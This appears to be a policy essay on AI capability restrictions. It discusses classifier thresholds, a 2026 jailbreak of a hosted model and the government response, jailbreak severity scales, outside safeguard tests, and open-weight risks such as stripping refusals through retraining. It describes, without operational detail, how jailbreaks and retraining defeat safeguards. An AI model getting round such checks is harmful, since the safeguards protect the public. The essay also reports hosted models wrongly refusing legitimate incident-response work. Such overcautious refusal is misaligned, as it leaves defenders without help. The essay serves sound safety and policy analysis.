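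Early access to the model also helps defenders less in biology. A vetted scientist may design a vaccine candidate faster with it, but somebody still has to run the clinical trials and build the factories. Many useful measures do not need the model. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment, though she stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert. In her view, the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, because developers' tests had clearly indicated that models would soon have it.

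Attackers face slow steps too, but the formula counts only the time until they have a model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers must also obtain materials and specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skills. This gives defenders ways to stop them without restricting AI, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Those measures could probably be ready well before a universal vaccine, so they are the more realistic conditions for widening access to a biology capability.

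### Milestones that would show readiness

The time since a restriction began is weak evidence that defenders are ready. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to concrete results: tested patches, protected assets, coverage of the open-source software that others rely on, and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy a fix. A reviewer could measure each of these.

| Milestone for a hacking capability | What to measure | What would mislead |
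|---|---|---|
| Defenders have looked | Share of critical programs that somebody has scanned with the restricted model | Total number of flaws found |
| Maintainers have fixed the flaws | Share of confirmed serious flaws with a tested fix | Reports sent, or fixes for minor flaws |
| Users have installed the fixes | Share of exposed machines running the repaired version | Patches published |
| Weaker organisations are covered | The same shares for hospitals, schools and water companies | An average dominated by large technology firms |
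| Services can recover | Time to restore a service in a realistic drill | A written recovery plan |

Reviewers can measure how many internet-facing machines have installed a fix, as the daily scans for FREAK showed in 2015. Machines inside a hospital's network are harder to count, so reviewers would need a sample of organisations willing to report.

A reviewer also needs to estimate how many serious flaws remain undiscovered. One way is to have two teams search the same program separately and compare their results. If one finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 100 are the same, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. The teams have found 250 different flaws between them, so about 50 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar models, because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. As a second check, the reviewer can run the restricted model again on the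 repaired program with the same budget. If it still finds serious flaws as easily as before, public release would let attackers find them just as easily.

For biology, the milestones have to cover other stages of an attack. Bernardi and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. DNA screening helps avoid harmful use, and a reviewer can test it by placing disguised orders for harmless fragments that should be flagged. Vaccines and protective equipment defend people who encounter the pathogen, so a reviewer can measure how many people the available doses and masks would cover, and how soon. To assess remedies, a reviewer could measure how many extra patients hospitals can treat during an outbreak.

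If defenders miss a milestone, that is a reason to keep a restriction only while it still delays someone dangerous. After that, the restriction mainly hinders the defenders who still have to fix the flaws.

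## Test the safeguards before opening a hosted model to the public

When a restriction still delays attackers, the developer can keep it on the dangerous capability alone and open the rest of the model to the public through hosted access. Before doing so, the developer should show that determined people cannot get around the restriction and that ordinary users can still do their work. Commey recommends measuring these two things separately. A single accuracy figure would be useless, because harmful requests are so rare that a filter that blocked nothing would be right almost every time.

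### How classifiers trade missed harm for refused work

A classifier estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen, the provider blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones.

Suppose that users send ten million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The numbers are invented, but any rare harm produces a similar pattern:

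| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Stricter: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 1 | about 500,000 |

The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but refuses 400,000 more harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. That may be worthwhile if a single answer could help somebody shut down a hospital, but not if textbooks already contain the answer. The developer therefore needs to describe the capability precisely before it can choose a sensible threshold. Even at the looser setting, only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful, so a single block is weak evidence against the user.

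The share of harmful requests that the safeguards miss also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The provider of a hosted model can notice the failed attempts and close the account. Testers need to make many attempts to find out whether the provider closes the account before one succeeds.

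### The safety margin in Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the threshold for blocking requests to the public version of its strongest model. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards.

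In early July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers should distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
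| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The requester's identity matters most in the second category, because a hired tester and a criminal may send the same request. A classifier usually cannot verify from the text that the sender is authorised, which is why the vetted programmes exist alongside the public model.

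Once an open-weight model can find a certain type of flaw, requests to find that type should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, much like raising a threshold in export control. This change only happens if Anthropic keeps testing rival models and adjusts its classifiers to match.

### The controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

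On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, citing laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

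Two weeks of talks followed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. Mythos 5 probably returned first because the government could approve each of its users.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic continued to negotiate with the government over giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including foreign ones. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to do several things, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists:

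- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the listed commitments includes a number, such as a minimum block rate or a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, so neither Anthropic nor its customers can predict what would bring the controls back.

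### Why the government acted

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the decision to issue the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

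Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order. They normally review export licence applications, but he said a letter informing one company of a new licence requirement does not need their approval. In the 1980s, GAO found that disagreement between agencies could delay decontrol for years. Commerce avoided such delays when it imposed and lifted the controls in June 2026, but it also acted without a formal check by other departments.

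Officials had described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner". They also worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, citing anonymous sources, reports a more specific fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

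The order was easy to justify as a precaution but poorly suited to the danger. Officials had a credible report that somebody had got past the safeguards three days after launch, and they could not yet know what else the same method would reveal. Pausing a hosted model is reversible, while data stolen in the meantime may be impossible to recover. But the licence requirement applied only to foreigners, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order kept the model from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners.

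### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It says many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named in the exploit test could reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and exposed routine defensive work.

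These results come from Anthropic, which wanted to offer its product again, but they have some outside support. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, to read the report, and she said the company was not paying her. After reading it, she judged the requests to be defensive, according to Willison (2026). CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also called it odd that the capabilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

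If Anthropic is right, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no risk, but the same jailbreak might have given them something more dangerous. To find out, testers would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos-class models can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it has given outsiders little evidence to check that claim. CAISI was able to run the test, and the public would have learned more from the result than from anything Lutnick or Anthropic wrote.

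If governments treat every breach of the safety margin as a failure, they will also give developers a reason to make their margins smaller. Fable 5 would have answered some of these requests openly if Anthropic had set a narrower margin, and there would have been no jailbreak to report.

### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9 percent, which is more than Anthropic's own text claims. The figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

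The new classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gave a figure for the blocks but not for the extra refusals, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's account can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For the behaviour in the report, the classifier may therefore inconvenience programmers more than attackers. It would be more useful if it also caught related requests that Opus 4.8 could not fulfil.

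According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did consider the original safeguards that strong, it is hard to see what technical finding justified keeping the public model offline for 18 days. Perhaps the testing came after the order, or officials cared more about Anthropic's cooperation than about the block rate.

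### Objections to the process

Most outside critics accepted that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release. Anthropic agreed, but wanted the power to rest on a transparent process set out in law. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that officials had no standing procedure for reproducing a jailbreak, testing it on other models and matching the response to the risk. Without one, the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute two weeks after the order.

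Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June and published by Rep. Liccardo's office, called the order a significant new use of export control powers. The president's executive order of 2 June had only just proposed a voluntary route for testing models before release.

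The effects spread beyond Anthropic. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Some foreign satellite buyers reacted similarly after 1999 by turning to suppliers that used no American parts. Eighteen days is much shorter than fifteen years, so the commercial damage is probably smaller, but customers abroad now know they can lose access to a model overnight.

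### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic also argued that no provider can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that requiring this would halt all new releases. The testing record supports it. CNAS reports that in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days. At the end of June Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the institute's was presumably narrower.

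If some jailbreaks are inevitable, a release decision has to depend on how bad they are. Anthropic proposed four measures, which it began to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | It works for one flaw or target | It works for many kinds of attack |
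| Ease of use ("weaponization") | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | Anyone can find it online |

In its July draft, Anthropic turned these into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop and assign CJS-0. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

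The draft's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could have would score high. A jailbreak that makes a model find it today scores zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw and can substitute for the model.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would also score zero or close to it. Anthropic would thus have been cleared under a framework of which it is the main author, which is a reason for others to do the scoring. The framework would not have ended the dispute, since the government and Anthropic disagreed about the capability gain, but both would have known which test to run.

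A drawback of adding the scores is that a jailbreak with a modest capability gain can score as high as a more dangerous one if it is broad, easy and public. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, where this may be reasonable because thousands of small attacks can do as much harm as a big one. In biology, where one success could be catastrophic, the capability gain should probably count for more.

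CNAS proposed an alternative set of four measures in June. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft has no separate measure for depth, but it seems worth adding because an attack on a whole network takes many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer would be of limited use.

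CNAS also matches the response to the severity of the jailbreak, from fixing it, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. Anthropic's commitments are less detailed. It promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

The framework has since moved from a single company towards the industry. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had noted in the summer that Anthropic's draft followed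 the same model. A government can use an industry rating to judge how serious a jailbreak is, but the rating does not commit it to any particular response.

Jailbreak reporting has developed more slowly. Anthropic lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with the company. It does not pay for reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness but points out that it does not cover chemical and biological jailbreaks, and that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A developer that does not invite reports will learn about some failures only after somebody has exploited them.

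### Tests by outsiders

A developer can choose tests that its safeguards will pass, so independent results deserve more weight. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same test on four models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

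Cost is a better measure than a block rate because it accounts for repeated attempts, and a reviewer can compare it with what an opportunistic misuser could afford. The result is good independent evidence for Fable 5's safeguards. But FAR.AI published it on 29 July, four weeks after the repaired version came out, so it cannot show whether the original safeguards were adequate.

The same results show that one careful developer can prevent only some misuse. A misuser will choose the model that is easiest to break, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 protect people only from what models with weaker safeguards cannot do. FAR.AI therefore proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, which at least answers the objection that the standard would be impractical.

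The security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past them. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, tested in November 2026, failed in 5.7 percent of chemical attempts and 6.2 percent of biological ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4 percent of chemical attempts. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 47 percent for Neon in biology and 13 percent for Astra in chemistry. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer that breaks the rules may still be wrong or useless. Even so, a small single-attempt success rate can be too high for a capability where one success matters.

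### The refusals at Hugging Face

The drawback of blocking harmless work became clear soon after Fable 5's return, when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the 9 to 13 July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

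Days earlier, Anthropic had listed log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers were not meant to block, so at least Fable's refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard. The June classifier may have contributed, but it cannot fully explain the refusals, because Opus refused as well.

The harm was limited because Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Its staff used the model to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A hospital in the same position might have had no substitute, and an intruder can do a lot of damage while the defenders look for one. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

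David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew a stronger conclusion, that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also noted that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. His argument is good for those tasks, because anyone who can run the open model can already do them. It does not extend to tasks that open models cannot do. Kimi K3, for example, could not complete the browser exploits that the best closed models completed.

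Developers could have caught the Hugging Face problem before release by having experienced responders use the safeguarded model to analyse records of past break-ins, and counting how much of the work it refused. Ordinary coding requests would not reveal the problem, because they rarely contain real attack commands. Developers should publish the refusal rate for each group of defenders next to the block rate for attackers. They should also test how long a responder has to wait for vetted access in an emergency, since approval that takes a week would come too late for a break-in that lasts four days.

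## Decide whether the weights can be published

Hugging Face's staff could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's approval because Z.ai had published its weights. An attacker can do the same, with no provider to screen the requests or close the account. Publishing a model's weights may therefore be unsafe even when hosting the model is safe enough.

### Why publication needs stronger evidence

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss, a language model whose weights OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it over three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could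 have published a corrected version, but the old copies would have stayed in use, much as the reactor papers of 1955 stayed in libraries.

Once a model's weights are published, a team with some skill can remove the refusals trained into them. Only one team has to do this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

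Removable refusals can still be worth including. Leaving aside some smaller terms in Commey's model, they do more good than harm if

*δm* > *fd*.

Here *m* is the harm that opportunistic misusers would do with an unrestricted model, and *δ* is the share of that harm that refusals deter. *d* is the harm that defenders would prevent with an unrestricted model, and *f* is the share of that benefit lost when the model refuses legitimate work. With Commey's illustrative values of 0.62 for *δ* and 0.13 for *f*, refusals are worthwhile unless defenders would prevent more than about 4.8 times as much harm as misusers would do. But *δ* falls once a copy without refusals is easy to find, so a developer should not expect the deterrence in the first weeks after release to last.

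A publisher needs to be surer than a host that a release is safe, because the harm from a mistake lasts longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mistaken release does the same amount of harm every month. A host notices and fixes the mistake after two months, while the harm from published weights continues for two years, until defences make it negligible. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake times the monthly harm times the number of months. To keep the expected loss equal, the publisher's probability of a mistake must be a twelfth of the host's, for instance 1 percent instead of 12. If the lack of monitoring also doubles the monthly harm, it must be 0.5 percent. Greater benefits from publication could justify more risk. For biology, where defences can take many years, the publisher's probability of a mistake would have to be lower still.

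### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the published model, but an attacker will modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers therefore modified it themselves, as an attacker would.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could collect specialist data and train gpt-oss further, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and others with extra training in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices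 meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | Refused almost none |
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below human experts |
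| Professional-level hacking puzzles | A slight gain, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Simulated networks | No successes without hints |

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

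This is the best published example of such a test, mainly because the assumed attacker was stronger than most real ones. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models. Other choices may have made gpt-oss look too safe. The hacking data were limited and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking puzzles. Only an attacker who can fail unnoticed, for instance while searching downloaded code for flaws, could make that many attempts.

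Other developers can reuse the method, but they can't assume they would get the same result. Retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking because it had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Leading models have since become much better at long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved a hardened network in every attempt, so a developer publishing a model that strong would start from a very different baseline.

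Few developers have reported tests like these. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned curating training data for safety, but only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests against deliberate retraining. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but a reviewer can't credit unpublished tests.

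### Filtering and tamper resistance

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

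They then retrained the filtered models on text related to biological threats. After 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text, the models still did poorly on questions about these threats. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as safeguards added after the initial training. But the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing was cheap. Collecting suitable text may be the greater obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much that would slow an attacker.

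The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example in a scientific paper. A further safeguard reduced this ability, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. They add that someone who can find the right paper may not gain much from the model. That seems true for looking up facts, but less true for applying them in a laboratory, which their multiple-choice questions did not measure.

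Filtering had less effect when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous documents from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still performed about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The remaining data may have been enough for it to learn the subject. Filtering is also poorly suited to limiting hacking ability, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to fix a software flaw as to exploit one.

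Research from 2026 gives further reasons for caution:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but the trend had not been tested beyond 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. A large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.
- *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) contains a proof that even perfect filtering does not determine how a model will learn afterwards. The ranking of the *Deep Ignorance* models by resistance can partly reflect how the weights are arranged when the attack begins, and not only what the models know.
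- *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. The largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after retraining on 100,000 tokens of medical text. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during training raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which was still only 0.01 percent of the original training data.

*DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* studied different subjects and models and used different measures, so their figures do not directly contradict each other. But together they make it hard to accept data filtering as proof of safety. A developer should have to show how the filtered model performs after a serious attempt to teach it the missing material.

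Safeguards added after training have a worse record. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Part of the problem is that each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of both and reports results for 21 open models and model variants under nine attacks. A developer that wants credit for a tamper-resistant safeguard should let outsiders choose the attacks.

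### An allowance for later improvements

A published model can become more capable even if its developer doesn't change it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, warned the US government that new prompting methods, tools and retraining can reveal abilities that nobody found before release (MIRI 2024). The provider of a hosted model can add safeguards when this happens, but if the model has been published, everyone with a copy can use the improvement.

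A reviewer could estimate the size of this effect by giving a model published a year ago today's best tools and retraining, then comparing its score with the one at release. Suppose, for illustration, that its score on a set of hacking tasks rises from 20 to 35 percent. A new model that scores 40 percent under attack today should then be treated as one that may score about 55 percent in a year. The allowance should cover at least a year, because copies of the weights will last longer than that. It does not account for cheaper hardware, which lets more people run the model even if its abilities stay the same.

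Tse and colleagues likewise want lower capability thresholds for published weights than for hosted models, but they do not say how much lower. They recommend a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its likely users, the conditions of use and society's defences. These are reasonable factors to consider, but without numbers, a developer that wants to publish can easily decide that its own model qualifies.

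### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It then published larger versions in stages while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. They found that readers often believed the text was credible and that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model's weights in November.

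That procedure was sensible for GPT-2, but we can infer little about current models from the reassuring result. GPT-2 could write paragraphs but could not operate a computer or carry out an attack. Propaganda and spam have to reach readers, so researchers had some chance of finding them, whereas an attacker who uses a model to find a flaw may leave no sign of it. The smaller versions of GPT-2 also gave a fair preview of the largest one, but a preview can be badly misleading when ability jumps from one model to the next, as hacking ability did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

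Moonshot moved much faster with Kimi K3. It opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Even a provider that examined every request could not learn much about misuse in that time. But K3 is far harder to run than GPT-2. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors.

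The hardware requirements keep out many opportunistic misusers, at least for now, but also many defenders. If a hosting company sells access to both groups, it is up to that company whether anyone checks their requests. The recommended hardware is also not a strict minimum, and a patient attacker may accept a slower machine. Hardware requirements justify a lower estimate of the immediate harm, but they are a poor reason for a permanent decision.

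Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened hosted access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The order was right, but the published model's safeguards were still easy to bypass. A staged release helps only if the developer decides beforehand which results would stop the next stage.

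### The dispute over open weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they have demonstrated its safety. Most models could remain fully open. For a model above a risk threshold, vetted researchers could download the weights, as they can already obtain sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank, while others could experiment in a sandbox without getting the weights. Tse and colleagues similarly propose three zones: publish, release in restricted stages, or suspend. They assign a model to a zone based on the most dangerous version someone could make from it.

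The main difficulty is that one developer's tiers do not bind another. Özcan and colleagues themselves note that in 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek published an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but the example shows that one company's caution may achieve little. Weights shared only with vetted users can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in 2023. Sandboxes avoid this but make some research harder. Tiers therefore make most sense for a model clearly ahead of every published one, because one developer's restraint then still delays access to its capabilities.

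In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them. It found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. NTIA's *Recommendations* tell the government to collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold is crossed. That way, the government would not give up the benefits of open models to guard against dangers that might never appear.

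Monitoring is useful only if the government can act before the weights are out. NTIA called the open-weight lag the "policymaking runway". In early 2024 MIRI put the lag at roughly two years. For hacking it has recently been four to seven months, which is barely enough time to pass a law. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its advice was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024. But the advice was explicitly provisional, and nobody should cite it now as a finding that publication is safe.

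MIRI put the burden of proof on the developer, who should publish weights only if confident that they will not cause significant harm. Evaluators would use every feasible enhancement to try to get dangerous help from the model. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities, the developer could publish. MIRI worries more about losing human control over future systems, because careless users of a published model might not take the precautions that a large laboratory would. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Waiting for such evidence is risky because publication can't be reversed, but reviewers would struggle to weigh a danger that nobody can yet measure.

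The best objection to MIRI's standard is that no strong model could meet it. MIRI itself wrote that no method can reliably rule out a capability, even after training. Applied strictly, the standard would also block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Confidence is still a reasonable aim, because a reviewer can be confident that a weak model is harmless and fairly confident that a near-copy of a published model changes little. The standard becomes prohibitive only for models that are both powerful and new, and mistakes about those models would do the most harm.

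Supporters of openness reply that withholding weights does lasting harm too. Outsiders can examine a published model's internal workings and check its developer's claims, which they can't do fully through hosted access. *Deep Ignorance* came with published models, which outsiders have tested. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Competition can also lower prices. Commey cites Meta's claim that running its Llama 3.1 405B oneself cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Published weights also let users keep running a model on their own computers if a supplier or a foreign government cuts off hosted access. Customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026.

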